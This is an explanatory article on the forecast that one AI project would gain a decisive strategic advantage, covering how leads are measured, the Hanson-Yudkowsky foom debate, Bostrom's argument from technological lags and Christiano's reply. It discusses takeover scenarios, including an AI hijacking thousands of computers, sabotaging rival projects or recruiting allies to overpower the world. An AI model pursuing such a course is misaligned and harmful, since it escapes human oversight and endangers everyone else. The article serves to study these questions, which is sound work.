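# The forecast that one AI project would gain a decisive lead, and how close its rivals stayed

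## What a decisive lead is and how a lead is measured

A decisive lead in artificial intelligence is an advantage over every rival so large that whoever holds it could dictate what happens next. From the 1960s to the 2010s, several influential writers on machine intelligence expected some project to gain one. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, paraphrased the picture that critics attributed to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which one project builds one AI that improves itself faster and faster, alone, until it can overpower everyone else. In the autumn of 2026, by contrast, first place changed hands twice within weeks. On 27 October the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5.5, from the American developer Anthropic, first on its index of model ability. A day later, in *Gemini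 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the company ranked Google first. By 17 November, when it published *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Anthropic was first again with a newer model and OpenAI was second. The next day Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, which ranked third, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

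Bostrom's term for the advantage in the old forecast is *decisive strategic advantage*. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as summarised by Katja Grace (2014) in *Superintelligence 7* for an online reading group, defines it as technological and other superiority sufficient for complete world domination. A company with the best model and most of the customers does not have this advantage, and neither does a country with the strongest army if the other countries could together hold it back. A project can have the advantage without using it. Kokotajlo imagines a project that could take over the world but chooses instead to use its AI to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects.

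If the holder uses the advantage, the result may be a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton need not be a tyranny. It could be a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise goes unnoticed, or even a moral code that everybody enforces on everybody else. All of these could solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race. A singleton could therefore arise without any leader in technology, for instance if support for one grew after a catastrophic war. Bostrom thought a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could also plausibly produce one, because an agency with such a lead could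 use it to keep others from catching up.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of two rival countries, defines it as beginning with a system that automates machine-learning engineering and ending with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The progress comes from *automated AI research*, in which AI systems improve AI systems with little or no human labour. In Gan's main scenario, a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months. Progress accelerates, so the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. A follower on the same path, three months behind, would therefore be only halfway up the scale when the leader finished. Other writers expect takeoff to be faster or slower. They also disagree about whether it would be *local*, meaning that it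 happens inside one project while the rest of the world stays far behind. In the early debate, people called a local takeoff "foom".

### First, far ahead, dominant

The forecast contains three claims that people often treat as one: that one project will get there first, that it will be far ahead when it does, and that being far ahead will let it dominate. The first is close to empty, since somebody is nearly always first. The second is about the size of a gap, so measurements bear on it directly. The third depends on how armies, governments and customers respond, which no test of AI models can settle.

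The atomic bomb shows that people can agree on who was first, and roughly by how much, yet disagree about whether the lead was decisive. The United States had the bomb in 1945, and Kokotajlo notes that the Soviet Union took four more years despite having spies inside the Manhattan Project. Readers of Grace's post disagreed about whether those four years gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage. One argued that the United States could have dominated the world if it had struck Soviet cities at once and kept replenishing its bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Neither claim can be tested, so the dispute remains open.

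Capability can also fail to become power because too many people share it. Grace points out that all the copies of an AI system together might be worth more than the rest of humanity's efforts and still give nobody a decisive strategic advantage, because different customers control different copies. She regards this as the usual outcome for a new technology. In a guest contribution to the same post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano explained that a small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the tool is good enough to make up for the group's size, and that the group usually gains more by selling the tool than by hoarding it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to make up for its size. He added in the comments that after a 1,000-fold jump, the team would still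 be smaller than the world's militaries.

One reader objected that a team need not outproduce the whole economy if it can control a well-chosen part of it, such as the armed forces of the major countries, and that stealing is quicker than producing. Christiano doubted the claim about stealing, because he thought others were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to get away with plundering theirs. But he granted that a very fast change in capability, especially one that surprised the world, could bring a decisive strategic advantage. The disagreement is therefore largely about how big and how sudden a gap can get, which is a reason to measure the gap carefully.

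### Four measures of a lead

The *frontier* is the highest capability that any AI model has reached by a given date. The *leader* is the developer or country at the frontier, and a *follower* is one trying to reach it. It matters whether a writer means a developer or a country, because the same country still leads when Google overtakes Anthropic.

The simplest measure of a lead is the difference in points on a test. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index, and the research institute Epoch AI combines many into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Points are easy to obtain but hard to interpret, because they depend on the choice of tests. On 3 September, Artificial Analysis's *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) scored OpenAI's model five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A few days later Artificial Analysis upgraded one test and added another, and the same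 two models tied. In October a larger revision widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. Scores also depend on how much is spent running the model. Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 points on its lowest effort setting and 58 on its highest, which cost ten times as much per task.

Rankings by popular vote may not show which of two close models is ahead. On the Arena platform, people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. In mid-November two Google models led there, four points apart. The Chinese technology site IT之家 counted them as tied in *AI大模型周榜* (2026) because the difference was within the margin of error.

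*Calendar lag* is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. It converts a gap in points into months, which makes gaps easier to compare across tests and years, but it describes only the past. The measure for the future is *catch-up time*, which is how long the follower would take to draw level if the leader stopped completely. Gan keeps the two separate, and a small example with invented numbers shows why.

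Suppose a leader is at 150 points and gains 2 points a month, while a follower is at 142. The gap is 8 points. The leader passed 142 four months ago, so the calendar lag is 4 months. The catch-up time depends on the follower's speed, which the calendar lag doesn't take into account.

| Follower's gain per month | Catch-up time if the leader halts | If the leader keeps gaining 2 a month |
|---|---|---|
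| 1 point | 8 months | The gap grows by 1 point a month |
| 2 points | 4 months | The gap stays at 8 points |
| 4 points | 2 months | The follower draws level after 4 months, at 158 |

A report that a developer is "four months behind" fits every row of this table. The two measures agree only in the middle row, where the follower progresses at the leader's old pace.

The follower's speed depends partly on its *effective compute*, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A developer that triples its chips and halves the calculation needed for the same result has six times the effective compute it had before. The follower's speed also depends on how much it can take from the leader. It may read the leader's papers, hire the leader's staff, or use *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

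Progress that comes from the leader has a peculiar property: it dries up as the follower gets close, because there is less left to take. Gan models this by splitting the follower's speed into its own research, a fixed amount a per month, and diffusion, a fixed share δ of whatever gap remains. If the leader halts at a gap of G, the follower needs

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months to draw level. Take the middle row of the table again, but let only 0.5 of the follower's 2 points a month come from its own research and the other 1.5 from diffusion. Diffusion then closes 1.5/8, or 18.75%, of the gap each month. Once the leader halts, the follower starts out at 2 points a month, has slowed to 1.25 by the time the gap is 4 points, and covers the last stretch at barely more than 0.5. The formula gives about 7.4 months in place of 4. The leader has nearly twice as much room as the calendar lag suggests.

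Gan's own scenario follows the same pattern. A follower 6 months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader, and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Gan took the 6 and the 12 from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated the share of diffusion that would make them consistent, so none of these figures is a measurement. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size, but a better-equipped follower can reverse it. If the follower in the scenario had as much compute as the leader and was still 6 months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

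An *idea lead* is the number of useful innovations that the leader has and others lack. It reflects what a developer keeps secret more closely than a test score does, but nobody outside the company can count the ideas, and one idea may be worth fifty others. Dividing an idea lead by the rate at which a follower finds the missing ideas converts it into time. If a follower lacks 20 of the leader's ideas and finds 5 of them a month, it needs 4 months to find them all; at 20 a month, it needs one month. An idea lead can therefore hold steady, or even grow, while the lead in months shrinks.

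### Released models and models held back

Outsiders can apply most of these measures only to models they can test, and the most capable models may not be among them. In early September 2026, for example, Google's best released model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). A flagship model that Google's chief executive had promised for June had still not appeared, and industry insiders were asking whether the company could catch up. Four weeks later, in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave a new Google model the same score as GPT-6 Astra, 12 points above the model that had ranked tenth. Google can hardly have developed the new model from nothing in four weeks, so its real position in early September was very probably much better than its released models suggested.

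A release can also be partial. Google at first offered that model, and the one that took first place in October, only to selected users. The same ambiguity affects *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) anyone can download and run. On 27 October the best model in this class was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 12 points behind the leader, but Moonshot had not yet published the weights. The best models that people could download were 26 points behind. *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) reported that Moonshot had made Kimi available by 10 November as a 1.56-terabyte download.

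Release delays can make the gap between two companies look larger or smaller than it is. If both finish equally strong models on the same day, but one releases after 1 month and the other tests for 5, the public sees a 4-month lag where none exists. If one company is 6 months ahead in its own laboratory but holds each model back for 5 months, while its rival releases at once, the public sees a lag of only 1 month.

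A developer may hold a model back because it wants more safety tests, because the model costs too much to serve to millions of customers, or because rivals could train their own models on its outputs. It may also prefer to use the computing power for its own research, and this motive matters most for the old forecast. In the future that Kokotajlo described in 2019, the leading companies at some point "go quiet" and keep their innovations to themselves. From then on, a ranking of released models would not reliably show who is ahead.

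## 1965 to 2013: The forecast of a small team overtaking the world, and Hanson's objections

The forecast of a decisive lead grew out of a short argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by the mathematician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

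Good wrote about the first such machine but didn't say how many projects would be trying to build one, or how long the explosion would take. A one-month lead would leave the first builder alone at the top if the explosion took a weekend, but would hardly matter if it took thirty years. Good estimated that simulating a whole brain, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, would cost about a hundred billion dollars, and he doubted that anyone would put up more than a small fraction of that in advance. Few projects could pay that much. But he also thought it fairly probable that whoever could build a machine with ordinary human abilities could make it ultraintelligent for double the cost. In that case, a rival with a human-level machine would only have to double its budget to build an ultraintelligent one too.

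### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about how fast and how local the intelligence explosion would be, first in blog posts in late 2008 and then in person in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. Their exchange fills most of Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a book published by Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The small team was Yudkowsky's plan as well as his forecast. In 2006 the institute, then under another name, was seeking money to build a self-improving AI itself, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate.

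Hanson opened with a hypothetical business proposal from UberTool, a company that has found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. It would sell very little and use each generation of tools to build the next, until its costs were so low that it could suddenly expand and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of his century long before others did, yet his tools never made his team radically productive, even at improving tools, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s.

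Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because the feedback was too weak. A better mouse does not change its user's brain. He expected an AI that could redesign its own thinking to become far more capable than anything else within weeks or hours, though he said his argument would hold just as well if this took two years.

1. A few deep insights matter most. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly *architecture*, the basic design of a mind, and much less the facts and skills stored in it. Humans and chimpanzees have nearly the same brain areas, and their lines split only about five million years ago, which gave evolution little time to build complex new machinery. Yet no chimpanzee does science. In 2011 he guessed that AI researchers needed about ten more major insights. Later the same evening he said that one or two might be enough for an AI to outcompete the world.

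2. Modest hardware suffices. He suspected that a mind roughly comparable to a human one could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or even from 1996, and admitted that he had no real numbers behind the estimate. His reason was that evolution is a clumsy designer working with slow parts: a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, while a processor of the time ran through two billion cycles. If an AI did outgrow its machine, it could rent or hijack thousands of others.

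3. Self-improvement feeds on itself. An investor who spends the interest on a bond gains the same sum every year, so the total grows as y = mt. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, the gain is proportional to what has already built up, dy/dt = my, and the total grows exponentially, as y = e^(mt). Human beings have reinvested their knowledge for thousands of years, but with brains that stayed the same. An AI could reinvest in the brain too. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten improvements lead to 0.9 further improvements each, and those to 0.9 each again. The process dies out after about 100 in all. At 1.1 each it never dies out, and the fiftieth round after the first brings more than 1,100. He expected one outcome or the other, because a steady climb would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

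4. AI systems can trade little of what they learn. If two AIs see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it, and their thoughts are then in different languages even if they run the same program. AIs with different designs would find trading harder still. In 2008 a programmer starting a new AI project could get data from elsewhere but had no ready-made learning to buy.

5. The gain therefore stays in one place. An AI can install an improvement in itself far more easily than it can sell that improvement to a differently built AI, so the compound interest goes to whoever made the improvement.

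Without the fourth step, the others would lead to fast progress for everybody. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to understand and install another's improvements would already be good enough to do AI research, so the explosion would have begun by the time AIs learned to share. Even if many AIs took off together, he added, people would still be left behind, because nobody can install an upgrade in a biological brain. His fear for humanity could therefore be justified even if no single project won. He told Hanson that it was much easier to argue that AIs would not race ahead of each other than that they would not race ahead of humans.

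Yudkowsky kept to most of this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the technical report at the end of the 2013 book. In the passages quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he ranked better-designed minds first, bigger or faster minds second, and more numerous minds third, and he expected most of the returns during an intelligence explosion to come from algorithms. But he could not rule out that a large agency would build the first such AI on huge amounts of hardware, and he acknowledged that chess programs had gained from shared techniques.

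### Hanson's replies

Hanson agreed that machines would eventually do most of the world's thinking and that the economy might then grow far faster. He gave the lone project a small chance, enough that he was glad somebody was working on it. Above all, he disputed that the growth would be local.

On insights, Hanson replied that most tools need thousands of small improvements, which accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He compared minds to cities, which work well when people have got many details right, and said nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to make one city suddenly worth more than all the rest. Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, which he called nowhere near enough. He estimated that the AI had to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, from well below one person to more than all of humanity.

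Yudkowsky thought that figure far too high. He answered that programmers would spend some years bringing the AI to the critical point, and from there two to six orders of magnitude would get it to molecular nanotechnology, which would provide the rest. Six orders of magnitude is about twenty doublings, the same series that Hanson had dismissed. Hanson was measuring total capacity, something like economic output, while Yudkowsky was measuring the ability to invent one decisive technology. Hanson still had a good question about what evidence there was for a dense run of powerful insights. Yudkowsky pointed to the visible flaws in human thinking. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

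Hanson said less about hardware. In 2011 he said that lots of people had the same machines in their basements. If an ordinary computer is enough, every competing team has one too. Cheap hardware therefore makes it more plausible that a small team could win, but it isn't a reason to expect only one winner. After the live debate he wrote, in a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, that successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously.

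Hanson put more weight on *content*, the knowledge and routines a mind has accumulated, than on architecture. He argued that an AI built in a basement would start far behind a civilisation that has been accumulating content since people first had language. He therefore admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts into a database by hand. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless and expected an AI to absorb whatever content it needed from the internet. That would let a newcomer catch up with civilisation, but rival AIs could learn from the internet too.

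Hanson found the mathematics of self-improvement unpersuasive. He argued that dozens of things in an economy speed one another up, and that the result is usually steady exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. A model that includes only two of them and leaves out diminishing returns can predict an explosion, but a real one needs a feedback loop much stronger than everything that damps it. In 2011 he added that computers had been around for decades without greatly changing the economy's growth rate. Yudkowsky replied that those computers had been running spreadsheets, which were clearly not comparable to human thought.

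Hanson answered the claim that AIs could not share improvements by arguing that nearly every technology starts with many designs and then settles on a few. Some early cars, for example, ran on steam. He said researchers in 2008 built incompatible systems because they wanted to publish papers, but companies with customers would adopt common standards, and improvements would then spread. Yudkowsky countered that financial firms hide their best ideas from competitors. At Jane Street, he guessed that his hosts used their own private programming language, and someone in the audience corrected him, saying it was esoteric, not proprietary. Hanson took this as an example of a trade-off, since a private language can fit its owner's needs exactly but has fewer people helping to improve it.

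Hanson also appealed to history. The arrival of humans, farming and industry had each sped up growth a hundredfold or more. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over land, and half from their neighbours copying them and intermarrying. Edinburgh, an early centre of the Industrial Revolution, gained some advantage but did not take over the world, and even Northern Europe needed its trading partners. Hanson thought the advantage shrank mainly because information leaked more easily each time. Yudkowsky expected the next change to resemble the arrival of humans. Three cases are too few to settle this, and the trend supports Hanson's view only if information leaks from AI projects at least as much as it did from factories.

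Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed more than their tone suggests about what makes a lead large in general. Hanson had argued that the gap between the best competitor and the others widens when competitors have unequal resources, when they work for a long time before anyone judges the result, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows when information leaks and when competitors share standards or need one another's products. Yudkowsky accepted all of these factors and added another, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input.

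Hanson himself described a technology that could give one laboratory a sudden lead. *Whole-brain emulation* means scanning a human brain and running it as software. The result is useless until the scan is accurate enough, but then the owner has a worker that can be copied at will. If computing was cheap by then, the first laboratory to succeed could run a huge workforce at once, though Hanson thought it more likely that computing would still be expensive. Yudkowsky believed that intelligence in general has a similar threshold, and compared it to dialling a telephone number, where getting 90% of the digits right does not reach the person you want. Hanson doubted that such a threshold separates chimpanzees from humans, and thought the two species differed more in their ability to work together.

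### How the predictions had fared by 2023

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores the two men's smaller predictions according to whose follower would have been more surprised by the next fifteen years. The reviewer put Hanson a little ahead, based on a small sample, but acknowledged that a reader who gave Cyc enough weight could call it a tie.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
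| Is Cyc a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or brain emulation? | AI | Emulation, by a little | Yudkowsky, weakly |
| Can AI systems exchange what they learn? | Hardly | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do one project's improvements help others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Does the right design matter more than human knowledge? | Yes | No | Hard to call |
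| Will a few big insights be enough? | Yes | No, many small ones | Leans to Hanson, but hard to call |

The verdict on computing power rests largely on AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that people usually treat as the start of modern AI's rise. Its main techniques were already known, but its makers were new in running a much bigger network on graphics chips. Over the next eight years, according to figures the reviewer gave in the comments, better algorithms cut the computation needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44, while the computation developers used in a training run rose more than 10,000-fold. The price of computation fell by a factor of less than 44, so developers must also have been spending over 200 times as much on a run.

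Several commenters disagreed. One argued that the real bottleneck had been researchers' time. Researchers in 2008 could have had a small language model working within a year if they had been given the recipe, the commenter said, but with modern chips and no recipe they would have needed many years to reach GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. This is a fair point about the importance of ideas, but it gives little support to the claim about desktop computers, because even with the recipe those researchers would have had to assemble a supercomputer or order special chips. Another commenter pointed out that a laptop can run a language model once somebody has trained it. The reviewer answered that models small enough to run on a laptop were much weaker than the best ones and could not go on learning.

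Another defence from Yudkowsky, also quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, was that developers need so much computing power because of researchers' own cognitive limits, not because computer science requires it. Nobody can refute this without knowing what a cleverer design would achieve, and the researcher Steven Byrnes was still defending the small-team scenario in 2025. Judged by the record up to 2023, though, the claim that modest hardware would be enough had failed badly. This only partly favours Hanson. If only a few organisations can afford a training run, a small team in a basement can't compete, but there are also fewer competitors and their resources are less equal. Unequal resources came first on Hanson's list of things that widen a gap.

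The reviewer found that AI developers had converged on shared methods, as Hanson expected, first neural networks and then largely one design, the Transformer. An improvement to the Transformer would help with speech and images as well as text. Developers routinely built on networks that others had trained, and they could make a working combination of two image generators derived from the same network by averaging their parameters.

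This verdict drew the strongest objections. Commenters wrote that averaging works only between models that share a starting point and their early training, and that developers train nearly every new large language model from scratch. One thought the reviewer had misread Yudkowsky. In this commenter's view, Yudkowsky's claim about source code was really about what a single AI has learned, and a training update for one network is almost useless to another. Others replied that hobbyists were already using GPT-4's outputs to train open models to behave like it. Yudkowsky's apple example was a more accurate description of how two AIs exchange thoughts than the reviewer allowed. But it matters less for the size of a lead, because a follower can read the leader's papers or train on its outputs without exchanging thoughts with it.

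One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* wanted to postpone judgement on most of the questions, because both men had been describing a period that had not yet arrived. The commenter was willing to credit Yudkowsky on the early arrival of very general AI, and Hanson on the importance of computing power, huge investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. It was harder to decide who was right about the value of human knowledge. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which favours Hanson, but in 2017 Yudkowsky had cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered Go without studying human games, as evidence for his own side.

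The speed of the forecast takeoff depends on self-improvement that feeds on itself, but the table has no row for it. In 2008 Yudkowsky described an outcome that would contradict this part of the forecast. Programmers would push an AI that mostly does not modify itself up to roughly human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then slightly beyond. The AI would keep improving smoothly without ever understanding its own workings or undergoing an intelligence explosion.

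## 2014: Bostrom's argument from the length of technological lags

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* allowed for smooth progress of this kind as well as for an explosion, and its fifth chapter covers how each would affect the gap between the leading project and the next. The argument depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with how far ahead the leader is when it starts. It does not require a small team or a brilliant design, and Bostrom thought that either a lone hacker or a very large research programme might build the first superintelligence.

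Bostrom measured a takeoff from the point where a machine matches an ordinary adult to the point where it vastly exceeds all of humanity combined. He called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. He looked at earlier races to estimate the likely lead.

### How far ahead earlier leaders were

Bostrom picked six technologies that both the United States and the Soviet Union treated as strategically important and estimated how long the slower country took to follow.

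| Technology | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Human in space | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
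| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

Bostrom concluded that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical, but the figures fall into two groups, with three gaps of four months or less, three of three years or more, and none in between. They also depend on definitions. The 36-month gap for the hydrogen bomb would shrink to about nine months if it counted a bomb with some fusion that the Soviet Union tested in 1953.

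Older secrets lasted far longer. China kept silk-making to itself for over two thousand years, until about AD 300, when a Japanese expedition is said to have captured silkworm eggs and four girls who knew the craft. Bostrom suspected that this story was too good to be true. Chinese potters were making porcelain by about 600, but Europeans didn't learn how until the eighteenth century. Bostrom took such cases as evidence that lags have shrunk as knowledge has spread faster.

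Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might be a closer comparison for AI, because using them doesn't require building a factory. British government cryptographers knew the two central ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, in the early 1970s. Academics discovered them independently in 1976 and 1978. Bostrom thought large software projects might be closer still, but he found it hard to give clear lags for them, since companies release software in instalments and rival products seldom do exactly the same things.

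Bostrom accepted that globalisation and surveillance might shorten the lags further, but doubted that they could eliminate them. Some projects will have better staff or luckier ideas, and a rival that has chosen the wrong approach may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the leader closely. A reader of Grace's post objected that a rival able to watch that closely could copy the leader's code and run it at once. Another replied that the rival might keep believing in its own approach for a while, and might have different hardware. With a huge number of competitors, the two fastest will probably finish close together, but Bostrom observed that strategic races usually have only a handful of serious entrants.

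### From a gap in months to a decisive lead

If a fast takeoff lasts a week and the leader is a month ahead, the leader finishes three weeks before the follower begins. Bostrom therefore thought it highly unlikely that two projects would go through a fast takeoff together. A slow takeoff lasts several decades, so a lead of months or a few years makes little difference, and he thought it highly likely that several projects would be under way at once. A moderate takeoff could easily produce either outcome. His six gaps support this, though six cases are a small sample. In a takeoff of one year, three of the leaders would have finished before the follower started and three would not.

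Even if both projects are under way, the follower can end up far behind if progress speeds up. Bostrom compared this to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the leader passes the top and speeds down the other side. The top of the hill is the *crossover*, after which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everybody working on it. In his example, a takeoff takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and the follower starts six months after the leader. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover.

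A four-month lead would also be enough in this example, because the follower would reach the crossover in month 13, a month after the leader finished. With a two-month lead, the follower would reach it in month 11, and both projects would be accelerating when the leader finished. To finish before the follower's fast stage begins, the leader needs a lead longer than that stage, which is much easier to get than a lead longer than the whole takeoff.

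The book's fourth chapter contains a formula for the acceleration. Bostrom set the speed of improvement equal to the design effort going into a system divided by the system's *recalcitrance*, meaning how hard it is to improve. In one illustration, people supply a constant effort c, the AI's capability I doubles every 18 months until the crossover, and from then on the AI adds effort equal to I. Recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that

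dI/dt = (c + I) × I

After the crossover, the AI's capability doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold in just under 18. If a second project follows the same curve six months behind, the leader is about 1.26 times as capable as the follower when it reaches the crossover. By the time the leader has grown a thousandfold, it is about 260 times as capable, although the lag is still six months. The example exaggerates the leader's advantage because the formula goes to infinity 18 months after the crossover, so almost any lead in time produces a huge gap in capability just before then. Bostrom offered the curve only as an illustration and said growth would have to slow near the physical limits of computing.

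Grace noticed a difficulty with the period before the crossover. Most of the leading AI's improvement then comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast.

Bostrom was confident that a fast takeoff would leave one project alone in front, but less sure that the takeoff would be fast. He argued that a takeoff, if it came at all, would probably be explosive, and he considered a fast or moderate one more likely than a slow one. He could not exclude a slow one, which might happen if, for example, the first human-level machine came from a large project that already used costly supercomputers and could not cheaply get bigger ones. Grace pointed out that few people believed a single project would dictate the future, and that those who doubted it often disagreed more with Bostrom's chapter on speed than with the one on leads.

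Bostrom also discussed what might narrow the gap during the race. Followers can copy the leader's ideas, spy on it, and learn from its success that the goal is achievable. Governments may tax the leader or break it up. Bostrom expected that a state would nationalise projects on its own territory if it saw a takeoff coming, and he thought a powerful state might steal or destroy projects elsewhere. An AI could be especially easy to steal because a thief could carry it on a portable drive.

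But Bostrom thought a follower could fall too far behind to benefit from the leader's advances. It might no longer understand them or have the equipment to use them, just as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders in front. A leader that far ahead might also be able to sabotage its rivals. If the leader is itself an AI system, it has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe. In Gan's formula, by contrast, the follower gains a fixed share of the gap, so it learns fastest when it is furthest behind. If Bostrom was right, that formula fails for large gaps, which matter most for a decisive lead.

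### Christiano's reply of October 2014

Christiano based his guest contribution to Grace's post on the view that the rest of the world normally overtakes a small group that has a better tool, and that the group will usually have sold or leased the tool by then. New technologies spread through the whole world or, in wartime, through one country or coalition. War weakens the motive to sell because the buyer might be an enemy. But wartime allies share what they have, and Christiano expected coalitions to grow until only a handful of factions were left.

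He concluded that anyone who expects AI to give one group a decisive strategic advantage has to explain why AI is an unusual technology. The main difference he found in Bostrom's book was that productivity might jump abruptly. He thought a billion-dollar team would need a 10,000-fold jump, and that a jump that large was conceivable but unlikely.

In 2014, world output was about $80 trillion a year and military spending about $1.8 trillion. These round numbers are enough to check the arithmetic, assuming that the team's billion dollars would ordinarily produce as much as a billion dollars spent anywhere else.

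| Productivity gain | Equivalent output | Compared with the rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | $1 trillion | 1.25% |
| 1,800-fold | $1.8 trillion | 2.25%, equal to all military spending |
| 10,000-fold | $10 trillion | 12.5% |
| 80,000-fold | $80 trillion | 100% |

A 10,000-fold gain is therefore one-eighth of what the team would need to outproduce the world. Christiano acknowledged in the comments that it would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output, so his number already allows for part of readers' objection that a project can dominate with far less than half of the world's output.

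If the project only has to match the world's armed forces, the necessary gain falls from 80,000-fold to 1,800-fold, or from about 16 doublings to about 11, which is still far more than an ordinary invention gives its owner. The size of the project makes a bigger difference. A project spending 100 billion dollars a year would need an 18-fold gain to match the world's armed forces and an 800-fold gain to match its whole economy. Christiano's reply is therefore strongest against the small team of the earlier forecasts and weakens as projects grow.

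Output is also a poor guide to who wins a fight. One reader of Grace's post gave the example of Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Others replied that the Spaniards had brought diseases they were immune to, and that many local rebels had joined them. Years later, Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find local allies too. The conquests support the objection in principle, but surprise was a large part of why they succeeded. Christiano granted that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the world of 2014, because nobody had prepared for one. He would have been surprised if that were still true once human-level AI looked close.

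He also described a way for a small company to become dominant without producing more of anything. If AI research capacity went quickly from a small part of the world's wealth to nearly all of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He thought this unlikely, and even less likely if people communicated clearly about what was coming.

Christiano accepted that a very fast change could be decisive, so he and Bostrom disagreed mainly about how fast the change would be. Christiano wrote much more on that subject from 2018. Others turned his reply into a general rule that a project must out-innovate everyone else combined before it can dominate. Kokotajlo, who rejected the rule, noticed that its supporters often cited Christiano.

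### Why four years of nuclear monopoly did not bring domination

The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, dates the American atomic monopoly from 16 July 1945, when the United States exploded the first atomic bomb, to 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded its own. This is the second-longest gap in Bostrom's table, and a single bomb could wreck a city. Yet the United States did not use its monopoly to dominate the Soviet Union or to stop it from building a bomb.

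For most of those four years, the United States had very few bombs. The Department of Energy (1993) put the stockpile at 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. More than two thirds of the 1949 total was added that year, some of it possibly after the Soviet test. Production was slow because it required an enormous industry. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) writes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the wartime project employed a thousandth of the American population at its peak and spent about 60% of its budget on separating the right kind of uranium.

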